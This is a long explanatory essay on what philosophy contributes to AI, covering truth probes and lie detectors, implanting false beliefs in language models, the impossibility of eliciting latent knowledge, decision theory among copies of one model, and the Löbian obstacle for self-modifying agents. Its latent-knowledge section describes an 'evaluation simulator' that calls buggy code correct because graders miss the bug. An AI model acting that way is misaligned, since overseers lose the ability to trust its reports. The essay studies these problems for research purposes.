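The first part penalizes probabilities that don't sum to one. The second penalizes hedging, because a probe could otherwise satisfy the first by assigning every statement a probability of one half.

| Probability of statement | Probability of negation | Penalty for inconsistency | Penalty for hedging | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
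| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

A probe that gets everything right and one that gets everything wrong have the same loss, so the method divides statements into two groups but doesn't show which group is true. Burns and colleagues also had to adjust the activations to stop the probe from detecting only which version of a statement was negated. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average about four percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. It also remained accurate when a misleading prompt made a model's own answers worse.

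The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes of both kinds in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Probes trained on simple statements labeled true or false, about subjects such as cities and animals, did far worse on statements containing "not". A probe trained on "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" may have learned to detect whether the two names belong together, which they do just as much in "Paris is not in France". Probes trained by Burns's method reached a low loss on Levinstein and Herrmann's statements but sorted true from false little better than guessing.

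They also argued that better data might not fix the unlabeled method. Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, but many other properties also belong to exactly one of the two, such as being what most people would say or what an encyclopedia would print. A probe for any of these would have a low loss, so the sum-to-one constraint, though a reasonable requirement on beliefs, doesn't single them out.

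In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions for treating a model's internal state as a belief. *Accuracy* requires the state to mostly match the truth on subjects the model has had a good chance to learn about. *Coherence* requires it to be logically consistent, so that a high probability for a statement goes with a low one for its negation. *Uniformity* requires the model to represent truth in the same way across subjects, so that a probe trained on geography also works on medicine. *Use* requires the model's output to depend on the state, which researchers can test by altering it.

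The negated sentences test coherence, and the probes failed that test. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser extent, and nobody has a principled way to decide how much is enough. The accuracy condition is also a problem for anyone looking for a model's mistakes, because a state that is wrong about a whole subject will not look like a belief. The conditions are still more useful to an engineer than a definition of belief, because each suggests an experiment that a proposed lie detector could fail.

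### Implanting false beliefs

Methods for detecting beliefs are easier to test on a model whose beliefs researchers already know, and researchers can get such a model by implanting the beliefs. Implanting beliefs could have other uses. For example, a model that falsely believes it is talking to real users during a safety test may show how it would behave outside the test.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried three ways of implanting 24 false statements in Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. They put persuasive claims in the prompt, edited the network's connection strengths directly, or trained the model further on tens of thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that another model had written as if the statement were true. They then measured how deeply the model held each belief.

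One of the statements was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. They then challenged the belief, either by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, or by having a second model argue with it for four turns. Finally, they used probes to check whether the network represented the implanted statement the same way it represents true ones.

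Direct editing worked poorly throughout. Prompted models used the false statement in their work but often abandoned it when challenged, and their activations for it still differed from those for genuine knowledge. Training on documents usually produced a belief that passed all three kinds of test, and some models tried to persuade their opponent. This training was least reliable for statements that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

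The gravity model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find errors in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. A dispositional account fits this result well, because the model has some of the dispositions that go with the belief and lacks others, a difference that a single score would hide. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which uses the same kind of training, averages three measures of false belief, so a model that passes one test and fails another can get the same score as one that does moderately well on both.

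Training on documents requires a new training run for each new belief. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, instead trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to believe whatever appears in a tagged part of its prompt. They trained it on documents about false facts, with the relevant fact in the tag before each document, and tested it on new facts. They counted a response as showing belief if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or prompt as its source. On simple questions, the share of responses showing belief rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. These beliefs were less robust than beliefs from training on a single fact, and the model gave them up more easily when a user pushed back.

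Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without naming its source. This raised the belief rate on several tests but made the rate harder to trust, because a model could earn the reward either by coming to believe the fact or by learning not to mention its source. They had defined "believes" as "behaves as if it does", and under that definition the two outcomes are nearly the same. This did not satisfy them, so they also looked inside the network.

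Their tool, called a Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation in the middle of the network is pushing the model toward. They used it to measure the strength of words such as "false" and "mistaken". A false fact in the tag made these words prominent in the original model, but in the trained model they were no stronger for a false fact than for a true one. This is good evidence that the trained model is not internally representing the fact as false. It is weaker evidence that the model believes the fact, because a person absorbed in a novel can also follow the story without thinking "false" and still not believe it.

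Sutradhar and Roger also found that a model trained on a single false fact becomes worse at telling real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, while their own model largely keeps this ability. Implanting one false belief can apparently disturb unrelated ones. Their preliminary attempts to use the method in safety tests did not help, because the small models often already behaved as if they believed what an ordinary prompt told them.

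Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used implanted beliefs to test lie detectors. Four detectors worked better on more capable models when the prompt told the model to lie. Cooney then tried them on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, which showed up in the reasoning the models wrote before answering. The detectors that relied on activations or token probabilities did much worse. A detector that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (guessing would give 0.5). This was partly because Cooney had confirmed the beliefs by reading the same kind of reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

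### The impossibility of eliciting latent knowledge

Developers might avoid this difficulty by training models to report their beliefs honestly. In 2021 Paul Christiano and colleagues named the problem of how to do this *eliciting latent knowledge*. It is hardest when the model knows things that its developers cannot check. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem mathematically and prove that a large class of training methods cannot guarantee a solution.

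They represent the world as a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which variables influence which. In their main example, an AI receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but neither the AI nor its developers observe it directly. One diagram, with its probabilities, describes how the weather actually works. A second describes how the AI takes the weather to work, and the AI's beliefs are the probabilities that this diagram gives after the AI receives the measurements.

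An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the one the AI considers most probable. If the AI gives sunshine a probability of 0.6 and it is raining, "sunny" is honest but not truthful. In another of the paper's examples, a football referee wrongly thinks that someone has bribed his linesmen, so he ignores their accurate report and disallows a good goal. His decision is honest because he is reporting what he believes.

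Friedl and colleagues first prove that if an AI has enough information to settle the answer, and adapts well enough to changes in its environment, its best guess will be correct, so an honest answer will also be true. The proof uses a 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt that such an adaptable agent must have learned the causes at work in its environment. The result suggests that developers could get honesty by rewarding true answers.

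But developers can only reward answers *they* judge to be true. Suppose an AI reviews code and an engineer grades its reviews. The AI still scores best by telling the truth if the engineer only makes occasional random mistakes, but if the engineer always overlooks one kind of bug, the AI scores best by calling code with that bug correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an AI can learn to predict the evaluator's mistakes, every AI that does as well as possible in training is an *evaluation simulator*, which gives the answers the evaluator would accept.

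The impossibility theorem covers the case where the engineer makes no mistakes during training. An honest AI and an evaluation simulator then give the same answers to every training question and get the same perfect score. Suppose someone later submits code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. The honest AI reports the bug, and the simulator reports that the code is correct. If the developers know only that training will produce some AI with a perfect score, they can't rule out that it will produce the simulator.

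The idealized setting assumes that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that every question clearly refers to one of them, and that the AI is never wrong about its own inputs. The two earlier results also require that the AI's answers don't affect the facts that determine its score. This condition suits a weather reporter better than the AI running the chemical plant, which changes the pressure by opening valves. The impossibility theorem doesn't need this condition. Dropping the other idealizations would probably make honesty harder to train, since an AI might have no variable that corresponds to the question.

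The theorem does not imply that training is likely to produce a simulator. Training may favor honesty for reasons other than the score, perhaps because reporting one's own best guess is simpler than also modeling an engineer. It may also favor simulation, since models learn from a great deal of text about what people think. The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that can distinguish two AIs that behave identically in training. Friedl and colleagues suggest giving feedback based on the network's internal states. But Sutradhar and Roger's experience suggests that a model trained to satisfy a probe may learn to do so without becoming honest. Developers would need to check the model's beliefs with another method that they had not used in training.

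### Whether philosophy changed the engineering

The reasoning behind the impossibility theorem goes back to Nelson Goodman, who in the mid-twentieth century defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before the date was both green and grue, so those emeralds alone could not show which color later ones would be. Similarly, "honest" and "acceptable to the evaluator" both fit the answers rewarded in training, so those answers alone cannot show which one the system has learned to be. Friedl and colleagues state the problem precisely for AI and identify the assumption that a solution has to break, but they do not solve it. Philosophers have never agreed on a solution to Goodman's original problem either.

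Cappelen and Dever claim that philosophical theories of content can help people understand, explain and "maybe also improve" AI systems. For theories of belief, the evidence so far mostly concerns understanding. The unlabeled probe is the clearest case of an engineering method built on a philosophical requirement, that credences in a statement and its negation sum to one. It failed philosophers' tests. Researchers found the training methods that implant beliefs best by trying several and measuring the results, not by deriving them from an account of belief.

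Philosophy did more to change the measurements. Earlier work on implanted facts mostly checked whether a model could repeat the fact and draw simple conclusions from it. Slocum and colleagues, drawing on Dennett and others, also tested whether the implanted fact withstood argument and resembled genuine knowledge. These tests exposed the weakness of prompting, which looked successful when judged only on practical tasks. An engineer could have thought of the same tests, or of trying a probe on sentences containing "not", without reading philosophy. But philosophers ran the negation tests, and the results gave developers a reason not to rely on those probes as lie detectors.

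None of this required anyone to decide which account of belief is correct. Researchers can use behavior and activations as separate checks as long as the two agree. After Sutradhar and Roger's reinforcement learning, the two might have disagreed. If the lens had shown the model constantly rejecting a fact that it acted on in every test, a strict dispositional account would still have counted the fact as a belief, at least within the range of the tests. But an operator about to use the model in unfamiliar conditions would have had good reason to give more weight to the activations, because training had rewarded the behavior.

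## What decision theory contributes to building agents

An operator who knew everything the chemical plant's AI believed would still not know what it was going to do, because that also depends on what it is trying to achieve and how it chooses. An AI that believes a valve is shut might open the valve, leave it alone or call an engineer. Decision theory covers the step from beliefs and aims to action. Its standard rule, used in the bus and taxi example, is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, Σ P(s) × U(a, s), where the probabilities P(s) are the agent's credences, or degrees of belief.

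In *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of a book by José Luis Bermúdez, Buchak (2009) notes that people use decision theory to guide their own choices, while theorists use it to assess, predict and explain the choices of others. Decision theory has similar uses in AI. An engineer can program its formula into an elevator controller, which then parks the car wherever the expected wait is shortest. Researchers can use the formula to describe what a trained agent does, although nobody programmed it in. People can also use the theory to work out where an agent will go wrong, without assuming that the agent calculates anything. The elevator is a modest counterexample to BobTheBob's view that decision theory has next to nothing to contribute to AI, but the other two uses matter more for trained systems.

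### Coherence and money pumps

The usual argument for maximizing expected utility is that an agent that does anything else can end up worse off by its own standards. Suppose an engineer builds an agent to rent computing capacity in Oslo, Paris or Rome. The agent ranks the cities on three criteria and prefers one city to another if the first is better on at least two of them.

| Rank | Price | Speed | Reliability |
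|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Oslo | Paris | Rome |
| Middle | Paris | Rome | Oslo |
| Worst | Rome | Oslo | Paris |

This sensible-sounding rule makes the agent prefer Oslo to Paris, Paris to Rome, and Rome to Oslo. If moving costs $10 and the agent will pay that to live in a city it prefers, it moves from Oslo to Rome, from Rome to Paris, and from Paris back to Oslo. It is then back where it started with $30 less, and would make the same moves again. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

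The money pump supports only one requirement, that preferences should not run in a circle. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern added three more. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles, a small enough change in the probabilities must not reverse a strict preference, and mixing two gambles with the same third one must not change which the agent prefers. They proved that an agent that meets all four requirements behaves as if it assigned a utility to each outcome and maximized expected utility. The utilities come from its choices. If a repaired agent ranks Oslo first and Rome last, we can set their utilities at 1 and 0. If it is indifferent between Paris and a gamble with a 70% chance of Oslo and a 30% chance of Rome, Paris has a utility of 0.7.

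Some AI theorists went further and expected an advanced AI to remove any incoherence that people could notice, and therefore to be *goal-directed*. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) explains this as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this doesn't follow. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, his point is that any behavior is coherent, because some utility function ranks that exact history above every other. A robot that twitches at random perfectly maximizes a function that gives 1 to its actual sequence of twitches and 0 to anything else. Even the agent that circles between the three cities is coherent if it values the round trip. The money pump counts against it only if it cares about where its servers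 are and how much money it has left.

Shah's logic is right, and *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that his argument is technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Lucius Bushnaq suggests one such connection. The less coherently a system acts, the longer the utility function needed to model it. The twitching robot's function has to list every twitch, so it predicts nothing beyond that list. "Keep the servers cheap and fast" is short, and it predicts what an agent will do when a fourth city becomes available. Bushnaq adds that the theorems don't require the agent to store its preferences anywhere, so we can't infer anything about its internal structure from them.

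Grace defends the weaker claim that coherence arguments imply a force toward goal-directed behavior. For example, an agent that already cares a little about money has a reason to notice the $30 loop and change the preferences that cause it. Training can exert a similar force without any theorem, because scoring final results makes expensive round trips less likely. These are good reasons to expect goal-directed systems, but they depend on what the agent already wants or what its training rewards. The money pump is more useful to an engineer as a test of a design, because it exposes the fault in the two-out-of-three rule before the agent spends any money.

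### Two copies of one program

The formula doesn't settle which probabilities to use when an agent's own act is evidence about the state of the world. This matters in a *prisoner's dilemma* between two copies of one program. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, an experiment with the language model Kimi K2.6, two copies read the same prompt and separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each copy's points depend on both choices:

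| | The other copy cooperates | The other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

In effect, each copy decides whether to pay one point to give the other two.

In *causal decision theory*, only an act's effects count. Neither copy can influence the other, so each should treat the probability that the other cooperates as a fixed number, q. Cooperating earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points on average and defecting earns 2q. Defecting is one point better whatever q is, so both copies defect and get zero points.

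*Evidential decision theory* replaces P(s) with P(s | a), the probability of the state given that the agent performs the act. If one copy matches the other's choice with probability r, whichever act the other chooses, cooperating earns 2r − 1 points on average and defecting earns 2(1 − r).

| Probability that the copies choose alike | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
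| 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

An evidential agent therefore cooperates when r is above 0.75, so two perfect copies both cooperate and get one point each. A causal decision theorist can object that each copy would have got two points by defecting while the other cooperated. An evidential decision theorist can answer that perfect copies always make the same choice.

The same disagreement arises in *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, people who take only the opaque box average $900,000 and people who take both average $101,000, so evidential decision theory favors taking only the opaque box. Causal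 decision theory favors taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the opaque box and the transparent box adds $1,000. Philosophers call problems like these *Newcomb-like*.

Evidential decision theory has an awkward case of its own. Imagine that smoking is harmless but that a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. Smoking would be evidence of the gene, so a simple evidential agent abstains, although this can't change its genes. *Functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, is an attempt to get all three cases right. The agent asks what would follow if the procedure it uses to decide gave a certain answer, wherever that procedure runs. A copy runs the same procedure and a gene does not, so the agent cooperates with its copy and smokes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) mentions the related idea that an agent should treat exact copies as entirely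 under its "logical control". It is much harder to say how far this control extends to a program that is only similar. (Programs that can read each other's code don't need to be copies, because *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes one that cooperates whenever it can prove that its opponent will.)

AI agents, unlike people, often meet copies of themselves, because many users choose the same few models. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine language models a prisoner's dilemma along with a score for how similar the other player was. Without a score, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven of ten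 trials, and never above that score.

When models switched, they often reasoned much as an evidential agent would, treating the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. But three models also cooperated when the prompt said that a similarity score was unavailable, so they may have been responding partly to the idea of similarity rather than to evidence of it.

To model this behavior, Kundu and colleagues suppose that if one player changes its choice, each other player makes the same change with probability b. With the payoffs above, a player that switches from mutual defection to cooperation loses one point but gains two with probability b, so switching is worthwhile if b is more than a half. They also prove that when n players are in equilibrium, each player's payoff falls short of what the best common choice would give by at most 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the game's payoff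 range. When b is 0.9, this maximum shortfall is 10% of the range for two players but 61% for ten. Large groups of similar agents therefore have a much weaker guarantee than pairs do, and cooperation was indeed harder for the models when there was more than one other player.

### What agents learn with no theory built in

Engineers may still have to choose a decision theory even if they let an agent learn from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens to such an agent when its surroundings respond to its general way of acting, or *policy*, as well as to its individual acts. Its practical example is a self-driving car. Suppose that engineers let the car choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and find that careful days are safer and hardly slower. Other drivers don't know which kind of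 day it is. Once thousands of cars always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of them, and the benefits shrink. The engineers needed to know the effect of a policy of careful driving, which they couldn't learn from testing careful driving on random days.

The same gap appears in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor knows only how likely the agent is to take one box. Call this probability p. The opaque box contains 10 with probability p, and the transparent box contains 5. Taking one box earns 10p on average and taking both earns 10p + 5. The average for the whole policy is

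p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

so the best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But many learning programs estimate the value of each act separately and shift toward the better one. At every value of p, taking both boxes earns 5 more, so if such a program settles down after trying both acts often enough, it settles on taking both and earns 5.

Bell and colleagues prove this in general, using a condition from philosophical decision theory. A policy is *ratifiable* if every act it selects is the best act for an agent that has that policy. They show that if a learner tries every act often enough to estimate its value accurately, and comes to choose the acts with the highest estimates, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. But it may never settle. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death has predicted which of two cities the agent will go to and is waiting there. The only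 ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A common type of learner favors whichever act currently has the higher estimate, so it never mixes the two equally and never settles.

The learner that takes both boxes acts as causal decision theory recommends, although nobody programmed the theory into it. Whether a learner does this depends on the environment. If the predictor foresees the act itself with 90% accuracy, an agent that averages its past winnings finds that taking one box yields $900,000 and taking both yields $101,000, so it learns to take one. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested simple learners on Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, and they learned the acts with the highest expected reward. Oesterheld (2019) adds that when an agent's rewards come from an overseer who calculates expected utility, both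 the overseer's decision theory and the agent's own can shape the agent's behavior. Training an agent therefore still involves choosing a decision theory, though the choice can be hidden in how the engineers calculate rewards.

The experiment on Kimi K2.6 shows how this could happen to a language model. In each round the model wrote 16 answers to the same prompt, and each answer's grade was its average number of points against the other 15. Suppose that 12 answers cooperate and four defect. Each cooperating answer meets 11 cooperators and four defectors and averages 7/15, or about 0.47 points. Each defecting answer meets 12 cooperators and three defectors and averages 24/15, or 1.6 points. Cooperating answers score below the group's average of 0.75 and defecting answers score above it, so training makes cooperation less probable and defection more probable. This continues until every answer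 defects and the average is zero, whereas it would be 1 if every answer cooperated.

After 70 steps of this training, the model's opinions had changed along with its play. It was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as correct. The researchers also tested the model on the 130 attitude questions in DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems written mostly by Caspar Oesterheld. On 24 of them, its answer changed from one that fits only evidential decision theory to one that fits only causal decision theory, and on two it changed the other way. The researchers chose the setup to make the effect easy to observe, and they think it very unlikely that developers would train commercial models on anything so close to the two-copies game. They suspect that the pressure would be weaker in ordinary training with several agents, and that developers might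 easily override it.

DTBench also measures skill. Epoch AI reports that 407 of its 537 questions have objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory implies in a given case, and that guessing would score 40%. Oesterheld and colleagues, who introduced the questions in 2024, found that models that answered them better, and were more capable in general, were more likely to take one box. According to Kundu and colleagues, Anthropic found a similar trend in its 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.7, with greater capability associated with more favorable attitudes to evidential decision theory.

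That doesn't mean the newest models are evidential decision theorists. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* also asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which theory they prefer, and both chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, which tested models from early 2026, found that they take one box and choose to smoke, as functional decision theory recommends. (The "thirder" in the title refers to a separate puzzle about probability.) The models may have worked out these answers themselves, or they may have read many online discussions defending them. Kimi's change of preference suggests that such opinions can be quite shallow.

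### Reasons for studying it, and the problem of belief

If learners can end up with a decision procedure that nobody chose, people have a reason to understand such procedures. In *Comment on decision theory*, Rob Bensinger gives roughly this reason for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work on decision theory. The work is meant to help engineers predict which designs would be safe and find the cause when something goes wrong, not to make sure that AI systems are "decision-theoretic". Engineers might produce a capable AI by trial and error, as evolution produced human reasoning without understanding probability, but they would be "flying blind". Bensinger compares decision theory to the theory of gravity, which is not a blueprint for a rocket but makes rockets much easier to design.

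Bensinger also quotes Soares, who describes the whole AI problem as finding an action that makes a function's value large, where the function measures how good the universe is if the AI takes that action. Decision theory is supposed to identify the right meaning of "if". In the game between copies, one meaning keeps the other copy's choice fixed and another lets it vary with the agent's own. A program searching for the best action will find a different one under each meaning, however well it searches. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argued that neither of two standard formulations of decision theory describes an ideal procedure that an AI could usefully approximate, and that aligning smarter-than-human systems with human interests requires a better formulation.

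The theorem about ratifiable policies is good evidence for Bensinger's view, because it uses a concept from philosophy to predict, before any training, what a large class of learners will do. It is weaker evidence for the more ambitious project of finding an ideal theory, since Bell and colleagues needed only an existing concept and ordinary learning programs. Researchers have tried to build a newer theory into learners. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) argues that both causal and evidential decision theory misdescribe the causal structure of Newcomb's problem, and claims an advantage for agents built on a different account of uncertainty.

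Wei Dai, who proposed an early relative of functional decision theory, doubts that people will solve decision theory well enough to guarantee that an AI's decision procedure has no flaws. In *On the purposes of decision theory research*, he values the work partly for what it reveals about rationality and partly for exposing ways that such flaws could make an AI fail. He wants the AI to be able to find and correct them itself. He compares this to factoring a large number, where it is easier to look for a method than for the factors. A commenter asked how anyone could trust a flawed AI to repair itself if nobody could verify the result. Dai replied that people have no formal definition of a flaw to verify against, and that an AI with a roughly correct way of doing philosophy may be more likely to improve than one with a roughly correct decision theory. The second claim is a guess, and it leaves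 the problem of trust in successors unsolved.

The question now matters in practice to developers who write instructions about how a model should reason. *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct* (2026) includes the view that telling Claude to follow exactly that theory would probably be dangerous, since nobody has solved decision theory, and that describing what a good theory should achieve would be better. It also quotes Dai's 2023 remark that his own theory shows decision theory to be "more puzzling than ever".

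Every version of the theory faces an older objection. The formula contains the agent's credences, but researchers have trouble establishing what a trained system believes, and its choices alone may not reveal this. In the bus and taxi example, the passenger gave the bus a 60% chance of being on time and valued punctuality at 10, so she would pay up to (1 − 0.6) × 10 = 4 for a taxi. A passenger who gave the bus a 90% chance and valued punctuality at 40 would also pay up to 4, so the two would make the same choice at every taxi price. An observer could tell them apart by offering a bet that pays 1 if the bus is on time. The first passenger would pay up to 0.6 for the bet and the second up to 0.9. But this works only if both treat the bet as separate from the trip and choose honestly.

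According to *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha, 2015), philosophers usually treat the credences as psychologically real, and economists as a way of representing preferences. The economists' reading avoids the objection, because it lets an observer use credences to summarize an agent's choices without finding them inside the agent. Okasha thinks the philosophers' reading is better for describing how agents actually decide, which is what the plant's operator wants to know. The money pump and the theorem about learners don't need the philosophers' reading, since the money pump concerns a pattern of preferences and the theorem concerns estimates that the learning program explicitly stores.

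Even a perfect account of belief would not settle the choice between causal and evidential decision theory, because two agents could share every credence and still disagree about which ones to use when choosing an action. But both theories have trouble with belief when an agent can read its own program. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent that met this standard and knew its own source code would already know what it was going to do. If it is certain that it will cooperate, it gives defecting a probability of 0, so the evidential formula has to divide by zero to evaluate defecting. Real agents can't work out every logical truth, but a self-modifying AI has to reason about its own program all the time, and it needs some account of what to believe about that program's behavior before it has finished running it.

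## Why a self-modifying agent cannot simply trust its own proofs

An agent that has to predict what a changed version of its program will do could be cautious and rely only on what it can prove. Proof is more practical here than in predicting the weather or other people, because source code is a mathematical object that an agent can reason about with far more certainty. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a self-modifying system that works this way.

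### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the computer's hardware, the machine's own starting program, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function that scores outcomes, with deductions for computing time. The searcher goes through possible rewrites and proofs until it proves a *target theorem*, which states that making a certain rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the program as it is. The machine then makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the searcher.

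Suppose a delivery robot takes ten seconds to plan a route, and its searcher finds a routine that plans the same routes in eight. The target theorem compares switching to this routine with leaving the program unchanged, in which case it would keep searching. If the unchanged program would find a two-second routine tomorrow, and today's rewrite would delete the searcher, then the target theorem is false and the robot should wait. Because of this comparison, Schmidhuber can prove that any rewrite the machine makes is the best one available to it, given its axioms and its original way of searching.

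Schmidhuber's theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. He acknowledged that it must ignore improvements whose usefulness it can't prove, and that in some artificial environments it would never prove a target theorem. He didn't think this should worry anyone, because if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, "then humans cannot do much either". That is reasonable if the unprovable improvements are unusual. But in 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff argued that they include one of the most ordinary steps a self-modifying agent could take, building a successor that reasons the same way.

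In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced a draft paper, Yudkowsky explained why he wanted something like proof. Suppose that testing leaves a one-in-1,000 chance that a rewrite ruins the part of an AI's program that represents its goals. If the failures are independent, the chance that the goals stay intact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, after 1,000 rewrites and about 0.005% after 10,000. Proofs do not accumulate risk this way, because they all depend on the same axioms. If the axioms are true, the ten-thousandth theorem is as safe as the first, and if they are false, the AI has a single problem that all its proofs share.

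### A parent and its successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied a simpler agent than Schmidhuber's. It has a goal G and a formal system T that includes ordinary arithmetic. It performs an act only if T proves that the act achieves G, and the same rule applies to building a successor.

Imagine that the AI running the chemical plant is an agent of this kind, and that G is keeping the pressure below a limit. It considers replacing itself with a successor that plans faster but follows the same rule. By reading the successor's code, it can prove in T that

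*the successor performs an act only if T proves "this act achieves G".*

To approve the successor, however, it has to prove that

*the successor performs an act only if the act achieves G.*

Like the two sides of the T-schema, one of the two statements mentions a sentence about the act, and the other is about the act itself. To get from the first to the second, the AI needs the principle that if T proves "this act achieves G", then the act does achieve G. Logicians call a system *sound* if everything it proves is true. The designers relied on the soundness of T when they decided that an agent with this rule would be safe to run, and they want the AI to be able to approve its successor for the same reason.

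The AI wouldn't need the principle if it knew which acts the successor would choose, because it could then prove that each of them achieves G. But a successor is useful mainly because it will find plans its parent would miss. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require the parent to approve the successor without working out its choices in advance. They call this requirement the Vingean principle.

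*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) defines the kind of trust the AI lacks. One formal system *trusts* another about a sentence P if it proves "if the other system proves P, then P". The plant's AI needs T to trust itself about every sentence of the form "this act achieves G".

### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that this kind of trust is almost never available. If □P stands for "T proves P", his theorem is

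*if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.*

By Löb's theorem, T proves □P → P only for sentences P that it can prove anyway. So if T is consistent, it can't prove □P → P for every sentence P, even though this only amounts to saying that T doesn't prove falsehoods.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel showed how to assign numbers to sentences and proofs, so that statements about them become statements of arithmetic. With this technique a logician can write a sentence L for which T proves

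L ↔ (□L → P)

In words, L says "if T proves me, then P". Suppose that T also proves □P → P. The argument then has five steps.

1. If T proved L, it would also prove □L → P, which is equivalent to L. T can check its own proofs, so it would prove □L as well, and would therefore prove P. T can carry out this whole argument itself, so it proves □L → □P.
2. Since T proves both □L → □P and □P → P, it proves □L → P.
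3. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
4. T can check the proof it now has of L, so it proves □L.
5. From □L and □L → P, T proves P.

The argument works for any sentence P. If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P amounts to the claim that T doesn't prove 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. A system that proves its own consistency therefore also proves that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

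The designers of the plant's AI might add the missing principle to T as an axiom, so that for every act the enlarged system proves "if I prove that this act achieves G, then it does". By Löb's theorem, the enlarged system then proves that each act achieves G, including closing every relief valve at once. If the designers leave the axiom out, the AI can't approve its successor. This dilemma is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

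In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver shows how strange the result is by imagining a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The assistant uses the same formal system and reports that it has proved A, a condition that would allow the machine to act. The machine knows that the assistant applies the system without mistakes, but it still can't conclude that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it knows the check will succeed. Sometimes it can't do this, because a short proof may show that a proof of A exists when the proof of A itself is too long for any machine to write down.

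Fallenstein and Soares argue in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014) that Gödel machines meet the same obstacle. A Gödel machine can't prove that a successor with the same axioms is consistent, because it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. It is also very hard for the machine to prove that any particular rewrite is *better* than leaving itself alone. If its axioms are inconsistent, its proof searcher can prove anything, so if left alone it might happen to approve the best possible rewrite. The machine can't rule this out, because it can't rule out that its axioms are inconsistent.

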